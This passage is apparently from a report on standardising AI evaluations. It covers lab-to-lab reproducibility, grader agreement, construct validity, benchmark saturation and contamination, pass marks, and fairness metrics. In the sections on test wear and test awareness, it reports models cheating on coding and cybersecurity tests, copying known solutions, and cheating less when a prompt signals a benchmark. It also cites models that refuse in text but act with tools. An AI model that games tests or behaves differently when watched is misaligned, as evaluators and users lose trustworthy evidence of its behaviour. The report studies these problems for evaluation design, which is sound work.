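Some of these differences may be due to chance. When the researchers analysed all the settings together, they found no significant effect from the prompts or from removing single tools. Temperature did significantly affect Model E. The researchers suspect that Model F was less sensitive because its other settings already limited how random its output could be. A standard that fixed the temperature but not those other settings would therefore not give every laboratory the same test. Such details are also easy to misreport. The exercise's list of key findings swaps the two models and attributes the decline to Model F.

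Effort may still affect scores, despite the results on prompts and token limits. On SQuAD 2.0, the institute that worked hardest on its prompt got the highest score. Seah and colleagues also caution that a more capable model might make better use of a larger token limit. Two laboratories using different limits could then report different abilities for the same model.

Hardware and software add smaller differences. A different chip or code library may round numbers in a different order, which can change which of two almost equally likely words a model picks. Faults in the test environment can matter much more. A keyword search found signs of such faults, including missing files and timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. The agents could sometimes work around them. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really named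 "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

Developers can also change a model between tests, whereas ISO 5725 assumes that every laboratory measures an identical item. Each institute could run its own copy of Llama 3.1 because the model's weights are public. But when a laboratory tests a model through a company's online service, the company may update the model without notice. A second laboratory that gets a different score a month later cannot easily tell whether the model or the method changed.

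### Do the graders agree?

A rubric adds another source of variation, because a person or a model has to apply it. Suppose two raters label 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. They agree that 85 are safe and five are unsafe. They disagree on the other ten, and each rater calls five of those unsafe. Their raw agreement is 90%.

But each rater called 90 answers safe and ten unsafe. Two people who handed out labels in those proportions at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is

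(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1. The figure is low because the raters agreed poorly on the answers that matter most. They agreed on only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them called unsafe. If the 90 agreements had been evenly divided between safe and unsafe, kappa would have been 0.80.

Two laboratories can get identical scores while disagreeing about which answers are dangerous. If each flags a different 10% of the answers as dangerous, both will report a score of 90% safe, and a trial that compares only their totals won't detect the disagreement.

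The agent exercise compared human and model graders on a detailed rubric. Each grader read a record of an agent's actions and chose from a list of outcomes, such as refusing a harmful request or carrying out part of it. Each outcome counted as a pass or a fail. The exercise had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One grading model disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

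The grading models tended to be more lenient than people, though not in Mandarin Chinese. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, human graders failed it for partly complying, but some model graders passed it because the agent had not finished. One grading model labelled a result an outright refusal even after noting that the agent had started the task. Errors like these can be mistaken for findings about the systems under test. When a larger version of one model did worse on fraud than a smaller version, the Korean team suspected the grader but could not rule out a real difference.

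Human graders also disagreed about whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. In doubtful cases, some graders felt they had to choose pass or fail, while others marked these cases as impossible to assess. The totals are not entirely consistent either. Model A's overall pass rate in English is 57.1% in the Canadian team's chapter and 60% in the French team's.

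More practice may not remove all of this. Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute, had already reported in the results of the second exercise that scoring is inherently subjective and that automated grading has limits. Tighter definitions would help with partial compliance, where the graders lacked a shared rule. The disagreement over the patient's data is about what an agent ought to do, and whoever writes a rubric would have to settle that question before graders could apply the rubric consistently.

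### How could laboratories get closer?

The simplest remedy is to give every laboratory the same test environment. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require providers to supply evaluation containers, which package the test with the software it needs. This would have prevented the problem with answer extraction in the GSM8K test. It would not help if the model ran on a company's servers. Any fault in the package would also affect every laboratory. If they all used the puzzle with the wrong file name, they might agree closely on a score that was too low. This is why ISO separates precision from trueness, which is closeness to the true value.

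Laboratories could also test a reference system before the one they want to assess. If several laboratories had agreed that a frozen copy of an open model scores about 96% on GSM8K, a laboratory that got 90% would know to check its software before continuing. But one reference system would not be enough, because the same setting can affect models differently. A laboratory that set the temperature too high might get the expected score from Model F and still underestimate Model E.

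For graders, Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on doubtful tasks in advance and defining pass and fail as sharply as possible. The institutes also gave their graders written guides and kept the models' verdicts out of the main grading sheets so that graders would not copy them. A standard could also require graders to reach a minimum kappa on practice answers. It would then need to specify the mix of safe and unsafe answers, since kappa depends on that mix.

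When a model does most of the grading, a laboratory can use a smaller set of human grades to correct the model's score. Suppose the model passes 84% of 1,000 answers. People then grade a random 100 of them and pass 76, where the model passed 82. The laboratory would subtract six points and report 78%, which would turn a pass into a fail if the pass mark were 80%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a free tool that makes this kind of correction, calculates confidence intervals and marks systems that are statistically tied. The correction works poorly with very few human grades, and it carries over any mistakes the people make.

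Bisconti and Galisai also want to change what reproducibility means for AI. A standard would require the measured property to stay stable under controlled variation, rather than require the same output each time. A laboratory would first get a baseline by fixing the software versions and the random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices. It would then vary the prompts, hardware and other conditions in ways that reflect real use, and report how much the score changed. The triage model's explanations could differ in wording as long as the share that passed the rubric stayed within the permitted range.

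Varying the test settings and measuring how much the score changes is broadly consistent with ISO 5725, which has never required identical results. This approach suits AI better than fixing every setting, since a hospital will not use the model under laboratory conditions. However, it gives laboratories more to disagree about, because they would have to vary the same settings by the same amounts. The standard would also need to state how much change in the score is too much.

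The network of AI institutes has agreed on guidance for running benchmarks. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says such agreement should make evaluations easier to compare. An interlaboratory trial could test whether it does. Perhaps eight or more laboratories would receive the same written method, rubric and set of open models, ranging from weak to strong, and submit their scores before anyone compared code. SC 42 could hold a similar trial for its draft standards, since its deadlines allow for one.

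## Does the score measure what the standard names, and for how long?

Laboratories can agree on a score and still be measuring the wrong thing. If eight of them give a hospital's chatbot 98% for safety, the hospital still needs to know how that score relates to harm to patients. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property people say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait such as personality directly and have to infer it from answers to questions. A standard that names a property such as "safety" or "reasoning" needs a test that has construct validity and keeps it for as long as the standard is in force.

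### From a word to a claim

Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring contested ideas such as democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluators face the same problem and should borrow their methods. They separate four levels: the background concept (everything people mean by a word), an explicit definition, the instruments (such as guidelines for graders and scoring rules), and the measurements themselves. Somebody then uses the measurements to make a claim. A safety test for the hospital's chatbot could go wrong at any point along the way:

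- Concept: the hospital wants a chatbot that is safe for patients.
- Definition: the chatbot must not help anyone take a dangerous dose of a drug. This leaves out other harms, such as reassuring someone who is having a stroke.
- Test items: a laboratory types in 500 requests for dangerous doses. If the chatbot can also order drugs from the pharmacy, these items miss part of the risk. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, cite evidence that models may refuse a request in text but still carry it out with a tool.
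- Score: the laboratory reports the share of requests that the chatbot refuses. A chatbot that refused every question, including harmless ones, would get 100%.
- Claim: the maker advertises the chatbot as "98% safe", although the test supports only a claim about refusing typed requests of this kind.

Machine learning researchers often skip the definition. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis observed in an early version of the argument, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), that researchers seem to jump straight from the concept to the instrument. A written definition lets nurses and patients object to what it leaves out without reading any code.

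Since nobody has a true value for "safety" to compare with the score, evaluators must rely on indirect evidence. One kind is predictive validity, which here would mean that chatbots with higher scores cause fewer incidents in hospitals. Another is discriminant validity, which the score would lack if it simply tracked a chatbot's tendency to refuse any question, because it would then measure caution instead of safety. Wallach and colleagues warn that a test with good evidence in one setting may not be valid in another, so a children's hospital would have to check the test again. Predictive validity is often poor. The OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the point that current evaluations often fail to predict how systems perform in the real world.

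Similar problems affect "reasoning". According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark on which three national institutes eventually got scores within two points of each other. Its makers present it as a way to probe informal reasoning, but a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to answer the questions. Models also do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they saw some of the originals in training. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but want people to be clearer when they extend the result to "logical reasoning".

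### Repeatable but wrong

A test can be repeatable and still invalid. In SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, a model must fix a reported problem in an open-source software project. The project's own tests mark the fix automatically, so there are no human graders to disagree. However, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a task whose tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentions. A fix that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail in every laboratory that ran the tests.

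Tests can also be too easy. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 random tasks from a successor benchmark, in which this was the most common fault. One task required that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address, so a model could leave out the required feature and still pass. Two laboratories running these tests would get the same result, so a reproducibility trial would not reveal the problem.

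### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues looked for weaknesses like these across the field. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 articles from six leading conferences down to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark of language models' capabilities and reported results. The experts answered 21 questions about each article.

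| Part of the chain | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Definition | 78% of the articles defined the property, but 48% of those definitions were contested |
| Test items | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks; 12% took all their items from readily available datasets, and another 27% took some |
| Score | 81% relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer; only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
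| Claim | 53% offered evidence of construct validity |

Test items chosen for convenience can make a score misleading in ways that are easy to miss. For example, if a benchmark reuses questions from an exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would be weak evidence of how it handles larger numbers.

Almost every article had a weakness in at least one area. The exact percentages deserve some caution because reviewers often classified the same article differently. On 46 articles that the team reviewed twice, agreement corrected for chance was only 0.52. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most influential ones.

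### How a valid test wears out

A benchmark becomes less useful as systems approach the top of its scale. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models, Δ, with the standard error of that gap, SE:

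S = exp(−(Δ / SE)²)

An S near 1 means the benchmark can't distinguish the leading models. Suppose the best model gets 95% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best gets 93%. The usual formula gives this gap a standard error of 1.1 points, so S is 0.03 and the benchmark still looks useful. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions in the formula with its square root, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. This raises the standard error to 6.0 points and S to 0.89.

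By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. That count depends heavily on using the square root of the number of questions. When they used the full number instead, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category, out of five. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the trend was not statistically significant.

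SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had checked, was close to its practical limit by February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every task except these would score about 84%.

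Saturation is a bigger problem for ranking models than for deciding whether one is good enough. If every triage model found 99% of strokes on a valid test, a hospital could not use the result to choose between them, but it would probably be satisfied with any of them. Contamination, in which test items enter a model's training data, is worse for a standard because it can make a poor system look good.

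SWE-bench Verified had this problem too, because its tasks and solutions are public. OpenAI used one model to probe three others on each task over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the line numbers of a change. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, it recalled a setting that appeared in the software's release notes but not in the task. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

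Developers can also make a test less informative without seeing its answers. If they keep the techniques that raise the score and drop the rest, their models gradually become better suited to that test than to the work it represents. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that the field understands much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks.

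OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty, and engineers who reviewed those 286 judged 249 broken. That leaves at most 482 sound tasks, but a score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so at least 105 passes must have been on broken tasks. Tests that checked too little could explain about 69 of those passes. For the other 36 or more, the model probably had to guess, remember or look up requirements that the task had not stated clearly.

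The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. It is therefore hard to know how much of the 57-point rise on the benchmark came from better programming. Models have also cheated on tests outside coding. The UK's AI Security Institute caught all five of the frontier models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, as Constantin (2026) reported in July.

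### Models that recognise a test

A score can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studies this in 37 open models and warns that safety scores may be optimistic upper bounds. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

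One small experiment shows how large the effect might be. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

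*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Correctly describing the test's purpose shifted the success rate substantially, and an incorrect description shifted it the other way. Some models may therefore fail a safety test because they have misunderstood its purpose.

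To account for test awareness, a standard could require laboratories to run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and report the difference. Subtracting a fixed number of points would not work, because test awareness can make a score too high or too low. Developers do not always publish the difference. Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

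### Eighteen months against three years

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and gave up on it in February 2026, so it was a useful test of the best models for about 18 months. Suppose a country had proposed an international standard based on the benchmark as soon as it appeared, and the project had taken all the time that ISO/IEC normally allow.

| Date | The benchmark | The standard |
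|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI publishes SWE-bench Verified | A country submits the proposal |
| November 2024 | Still useful | Members approve the project |
| February 2026 | OpenAI drops it and recommends SWE-Bench Pro | Work on the drafts continues |
| July 2026 | OpenAI withdraws that recommendation too | Work on the drafts continues |
| April 2028 | | ISO/IEC publish the standard |
| April 2033 | | The period in which users can expect the text to stay the same ends |

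A faster project might not have helped. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The recommendation had lasted 135 days, while the proposal and enquiry ballots for an International Standard together take at least 140 days, not counting drafting.

Coding benchmarks may be an extreme case, because developers compete so hard on them. An outdated benchmark may still be good enough for weaker models. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, still describes the benchmark but labels it "Flawed". Formulas and procedures last much longer than test questions. Sensitivity, for example, will mean the same thing in 2033, even if today's patient records are no longer a fair test.

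### Publish the questions or hide them?

Outsiders could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read its public tasks. But publishing tasks also makes it easier for the questions and answers to enter training data. A formal standard is a published document, so a committee that printed test questions in an annex would give them to every developer.

Secret questions are less likely to leak, but outsiders cannot check them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of an internal OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it had chosen or checked the tasks. If a third of a secret test's questions were faulty, as the engineers found for SWE-Bench Pro, a company that failed could not show that the test was to blame.

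Secrecy may not keep a test useful for long either. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. This is weak evidence, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and it concerns saturation rather than leaks. They found more promising signs that expert-curated benchmarks and those with more questions resist saturation.

Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an audit trail covering how people reviewed the tasks, which ones they removed, what unstated requirements the tests contained and what precautions they took against leaks. If part of the benchmark was cleaner than the rest, the audit trail would also include a separate score for that part. The makers of a secret test could publish most of this without revealing the questions, although readers would still have to trust them.

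### Can a standard outlast its tests?

One option is to standardise how people build and retire tests but let them choose the questions. Bean and colleagues' checklist could supply much of the text, since it covers defining the property, choosing representative items, checking for contamination and analysing errors. Akhtar and colleagues add that benchmark makers should decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. An auditor could check most of these steps, and the steps would not go out of date with every new model.

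However, as with NIST's TEVV-Athlon, scores from different organisations would not be comparable, because each could write tests of a different difficulty. Koch and Wellbrock cite research that found design choices can make an agent's performance look up to 100% better or worse in relative terms. The rule for retiring a test would also have to specify a formula, because in the saturation example above, the choice of formula determined whether the benchmark still looked useful.

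A second approach is to keep the test items in a register outside the standard. The standard would define the property and the scoring method, while a maintenance group replaced old items and numbered each version. Laboratories could all use the same version, so their scores would be comparable until the next update. In a related proposal for stress tests, Bisconti and Galisai would have standards require periodically updated libraries of simulated threats.

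Comparing scores across versions would be harder. Suppose one chatbot gets 80% on the 2026 items and another gets 76% on the 2027 items. If an unchanged reference model got 70% in 2026 and 62% in 2027, the new items are probably harder, and the second chatbot may be better. But this assumes that the new items are harder for all models by about the same amount. The maintenance group could also turn a pass into a fail without any country having voted on the change. Requiring a ballot for each update would prevent that but bring back the delay.

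The third option is a trusted custodian that keeps the questions private, runs the tests and publishes the results. All systems would face the same questions, as in NIST's programme with hidden test data, so this option offers the best comparison between systems tested at the same time. But other laboratories could not repeat the test unless the custodian shared the questions with them, and everyone would depend on the custodian's competence. This option would also be expensive. OpenAI has a benchmark for which experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, and it describes this benchmark as resource-intensive.

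Questions could still leak, because when a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives them during the test. The custodian would therefore need strict contracts or a regular supply of new questions. New questions would make scores from different years harder to compare, as they would with a register.

Companies would also need a way to challenge a result. Brundage and colleagues want audited companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors, without undue influence over the conclusions. A custodian could let independent experts inspect disputed questions in confidence, and could publish each set of questions after retiring it. Publication would let a company check whether an old test had been fair, though perhaps too late to win back a lost customer.

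## Who decides what score is good enough?

A hospital with a valid test of a triage model, run by a custodian it trusts, may still not know whether to buy the model, because somebody has to choose the pass mark. General AI standards mostly leave the pass mark to the provider, the company that supplies the system, and require it to justify its choice. Europe's draft standard on bias takes the same approach to fairness, where several reasonable metrics conflict.

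### Why general standards leave the choice to others

Tolerable error differs from sector to sector, as Bisconti and Galisai argue. It also depends on what other checks are in place. A triage model that misses one urgent patient in ten is less dangerous if a nurse also examines everyone on arrival.

Measurements can inform the choice but cannot settle it. Whether the triage model's more sensitive setting is worth its extra false alarms depends on how people weigh serious harm to a few patients against longer waits for many others. That is a value judgement, and a committee of technical experts has no special authority to make it for every hospital.

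According to its scope, JTC 21's draft prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but does not specify acceptable levels of risk. The criteria can be objective in the sense that two people would check them in the same way. One company could set a limit of one missed stroke in 50 and another a limit of one in 20, and both would be objective in this sense. Providers must also take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a miss rate that is acceptable today may stop being acceptable once rival products halve it.

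ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), the final draft of an international Technical Specification, describes its techniques as "agnostic of context". A bank and a hospital could both use them, but each would have to decide how much bias is too much.

### What is an "appropriate" level of accuracy?

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which can significantly affect people's health, safety or rights, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but it does not say what level is appropriate. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) analyse what a provider has to decide to meet this requirement. They note that accuracy in the Act means how well a system performs its intended task, not simply the share of correct answers.

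Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' main example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles. One such app came with a claim of 99.8% accuracy. As with sepsis, a program that never flagged a mole could score about as well, because melanoma is so rare. They identify four choices that determine whether such a system seems accurate enough. They call these "techno-normative" because each is partly technical and partly a judgement about which harms matter.

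A missed melanoma may go untreated, whereas a false alarm leads to anxiety and an unnecessary appointment. Accuracy counts the two errors equally. A developer could instead count each missed melanoma as U false alarms. Suppose model A misses five melanomas and raises 1,000 false alarms, while model B misses ten and raises 500. Their penalties are 5U + 1,000 and 10U + 500, so A is better only if U is greater than 100. No experiment can show whether a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, and some people would object to putting both on one scale.

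A developer can combine precision and recall into a single figure, such as an F-score, but outsiders will then find it hard to tell how much weight each received. Separate figures are more transparent, though the developer still weights them by setting a minimum for each. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers that avoids a combined figure. Researchers use four levels to grade the likelihood and severity of effects on each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights, so mild effects on other rights cannot hide a severe effect on privacy.

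Melanoma can look different in different populations, so a melanoma detection model's score depends on whose moles are in the test set. Developers often try to keep the same proportions of, say, men and women in the training and test data. This gets harder with every property they add. Two sexes, five age bands, six skin types and two diagnoses make 120 combinations, and some may contain hardly any pictures. A developer who balances each property separately could still end up with very few dark-skinned women and fail to notice that the model works badly for them.

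A developer can compare the software with people who do the same job, but has to decide whether to use, for example, the average dermatologist or the best. If the software replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it should outperform the dermatologists. A lower level may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. If the software does something new, there is no existing procedure to compare it with. The developer also has to decide whether the model must reach the threshold for every group of patients or only on average.

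The Act requires providers to document and justify their metrics and to state the expected accuracy, both overall and for relevant groups. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across so many uses. They expect European standards to focus on procedure and leave the value judgements to providers and, ultimately, to enforcement agencies.

The paper's conclusion is convincing for the Act as a whole but less so for a single use of AI. The paper does not examine the EU's separate rules for medical devices, and a threshold for melanoma software would most naturally come from that sector.

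### When fairness metrics conflict

A pass mark for fairness is harder to choose because people disagree about what to measure. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes a hypothetical tool that screens job applicants, who wear either blue or red shoes. Employers have discriminated against the red-shoe group in the past. Each group has 100 applicants, and 50 of those in blue shoes and 20 of those in red shoes are qualified.

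Suppose the tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and wrongly selects 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Blue shoes | Red shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Total selected | 45 | 24 |
| Share of selections that are right | 89% | 67% |

Whether the tool is fair depends on the definition:

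- Demographic parity requires it to select the same share of each group. It fails, with 45% and 24%.
- Equal opportunity requires it to find the same share of qualified applicants. It passes, with 80% for both.
- Predictive equality requires it to wrongly select the same share of unqualified applicants. It passes, with 10% for both.
- Predictive parity requires its selections to be right equally often. It fails, with 89% and 67%.

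The tool treats equally qualified people alike in both groups, but there are fewer qualified red-shoe applicants to find and more unqualified ones to select by mistake. If r is the share of qualified applicants it selects and w is the share of unqualified ones, then

right selections / wrong selections = (qualified / unqualified) × (r / w).

This is (50/50) × 8 for the blue-shoe group, or eight right selections for every wrong one, and (20/80) × 8 for the red-shoe group, or two for every wrong one.

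The developer can correct one inequality only by creating another. To make selections equally reliable for both groups, the tool could still select 16 qualified red-shoe applicants but only two unqualified ones. It would then wrongly select 2.5% of unqualified red-shoe applicants but 10% of unqualified blue-shoe applicants. If it instead selected 30 people from each group, it would have to select at least ten unqualified red-shoe applicants and pass over at least 20 qualified blue-shoe applicants, even if it identified every qualified applicant correctly.

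The general result is that no tool that selects anybody can satisfy all four definitions exactly if the groups have different shares of qualified people and each group has some who are unqualified and some who are qualified. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, the tool selects this share of the group:

w + p(r − w)

Equal opportunity and predictive equality require r and w to be the same for both groups. Since p differs, the groups can then have equal selection rates only if r = w, meaning the tool is no more likely to select a qualified person than an unqualified one. Its selections would then be right 50% of the time for one group and 20% for the other, so it would fail predictive parity. A perfect tool would select 50 people from one group and 20 from the other, so it would satisfy every definition except demographic parity.

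This conflict arises when the definitions require exact equality, so the size of the permitted gap also matters. If 45 of the red-shoe applicants were qualified instead of 20, the same error rates would produce selection rates of 45% and 41.5%, and 89% and 87% of those selected would be qualified. A provider that allowed gaps of five percentage points could then meet all four definitions.

All but one of the definitions also depend on knowing who is qualified. If that information comes from past hiring decisions, the old discrimination may partly explain why only 20 red-shoe applicants count as qualified. Demographic parity avoids this problem, but only by ignoring qualifications.

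### What the European draft on bias requires

At the Commission's formal request, JTC 21 is developing prEN 18283, a standard on managing bias, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) lists a draft dated November 2026. The draft covers bias in the data used to build or assess a system and bias from design choices in the algorithm.

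The draft acknowledges that providers cannot optimise every bias metric at once, as Napolitano reports. It does not choose one for them. Instead, the provider has to:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the categories in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, disability and age.
2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Fix its error tolerances before testing.
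4. Record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company whose model misses its target can lower the target. Fixing the tolerances in advance prevents this, but the company can still choose generous ones. An auditor may also find it hard to tell whether the company had privately run the test before setting the tolerances.

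The draft also requires the provider to prove that the system is acceptable, and this burden of proof can matter as much as the tolerance. Suppose the maker of the screening tool chooses equal opportunity and allows a gap of five percentage points. The tool found 80% of qualified applicants in both groups, so the measured gap is zero. But the test included only 50 qualified people in one group and 20 in the other, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap extends about 21 points either way. The tool would fail if the whole interval had to be within the tolerance, but it would pass easily if the authorities had to prove that it was unfair. To get the whole interval within the tolerance with the same measured rates, the maker would need about 490 qualified people in each group, and therefore roughly 2,500 red-shoe applicants.

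Providers must test their data and the system's output, but the draft recommends, rather than requires, testing real-world outcomes. The provider of a hiring tool would have to check whom the tool recommends, but not whom employers hire. If managers trusted its recommendations more for one group than for another, the required tests could miss the resulting difference in hiring.

### The provider, a sector standard or a regulator

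Meta's job adverts on Facebook show what can happen when a provider decides what its system should achieve. In France, Facebook showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta argued that its algorithms are just meant to reach the people most interested in an advert. In 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equalities regulator both found the system discriminatory. A provider usually knows its system better than anyone else and can revise its targets quickly. But the aim Meta chose also suited its business, and the rulings came only after Global Witness, a campaign group, had investigated the adverts.

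One sector standard that sets a pass mark is ISO 15197, which covers the blood glucose meters that people with diabetes use at home. Its 2013 edition requires at least 95% of a meter's readings to be within 15 milligrams per decilitre of the reference value when that value is below 100, and within 15% when it is 100 or higher. If the reference value is 200, for example, a reading between 170 and 230 counts as accurate. The committee still made a value judgement when it allowed up to one reading in 20 to fall outside these limits. It could agree on numbers because all the meters do the same job, laboratories can establish a reference value, and doctors understand what a wrong reading might lead a patient to do.

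AI has few comparable standards. Bisconti and Galisai want general standards to include "hooks", places where a sector can insert its own targets. Their clinical example would also require a model's confidence estimates to remain reliable across demographic groups. SC 42 and ISO's health informatics committee have started work on bias in healthcare AI. DIN's *Identification and treatment of unwanted bias in AI by healthcare* gives 19 March 2026 as the start date. The resulting document will cover how health organisations buy, introduce and monitor AI systems, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The description refers to models that are less accurate for some groups but does not mention a limit on the difference in accuracy.

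A sector standard can also create confusion about who checks what. Bisconti and Galisai warn that the authority for the sector and the authority for digital technology may each assume the other is responsible. A melanoma detector could then meet the general testing requirements without anyone checking it against the medical threshold.

Regulators can set a number themselves. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include the "four-fifths rule". Under this rule, the agencies would generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The screening tool's ratio of 24/45, or 53%, would fall well below that threshold. The threshold was more a reason to investigate than a pass mark, because an employer could still defend a procedure by showing that it was related to the job.

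Unlike a company or standards committee, a regulator has the legal authority to set a threshold for everyone it regulates. But setting a threshold also means choosing a metric. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, so it flags the screening tool even though the tool finds qualified applicants equally often in both groups.

### Do companies get to define their own duty?

Napolitano objects that letting providers set their own pass marks gives companies too much power over what counts as fair. Most high-risk systems used in employment, credit, education and welfare do not need an external audit before release, so the company that chooses the metric and the tolerance also judges whether it has met them. Applicants have no right to see these choices in advance, because only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. Someone rejected for a job because of a badly chosen threshold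 may never learn that there was anything to challenge.

The scope of prEN 18283 strengthens this objection. DIN describes the standard's subject as bias that the provider and deployer do not want, "according to their specification of the AI system". A company might argue that a difference between groups was part of its specification and therefore not bias. The scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, which should limit this argument. A specification also does not exempt anyone from discrimination law, as Meta found. But the wording could lead to disputes over whether a particular difference needs testing.

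Defenders of provider-set marks can reply that a single general number would be arbitrary. A five-point tolerance might be too loose for a tool that allocates organ transplants and needlessly strict for one that recommends films. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) warns that European standards on bias could be either too vague to help or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems. It also questions whether standards bodies are entitled to settle such matters. A committee that decides alone arguably lacks legitimacy, but if it waits for groups with opposing interests to agree, it may never decide. Its work is also hard for outsiders to follow, a concern that the European Ombudsman, the EU's own complaints body, has raised in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

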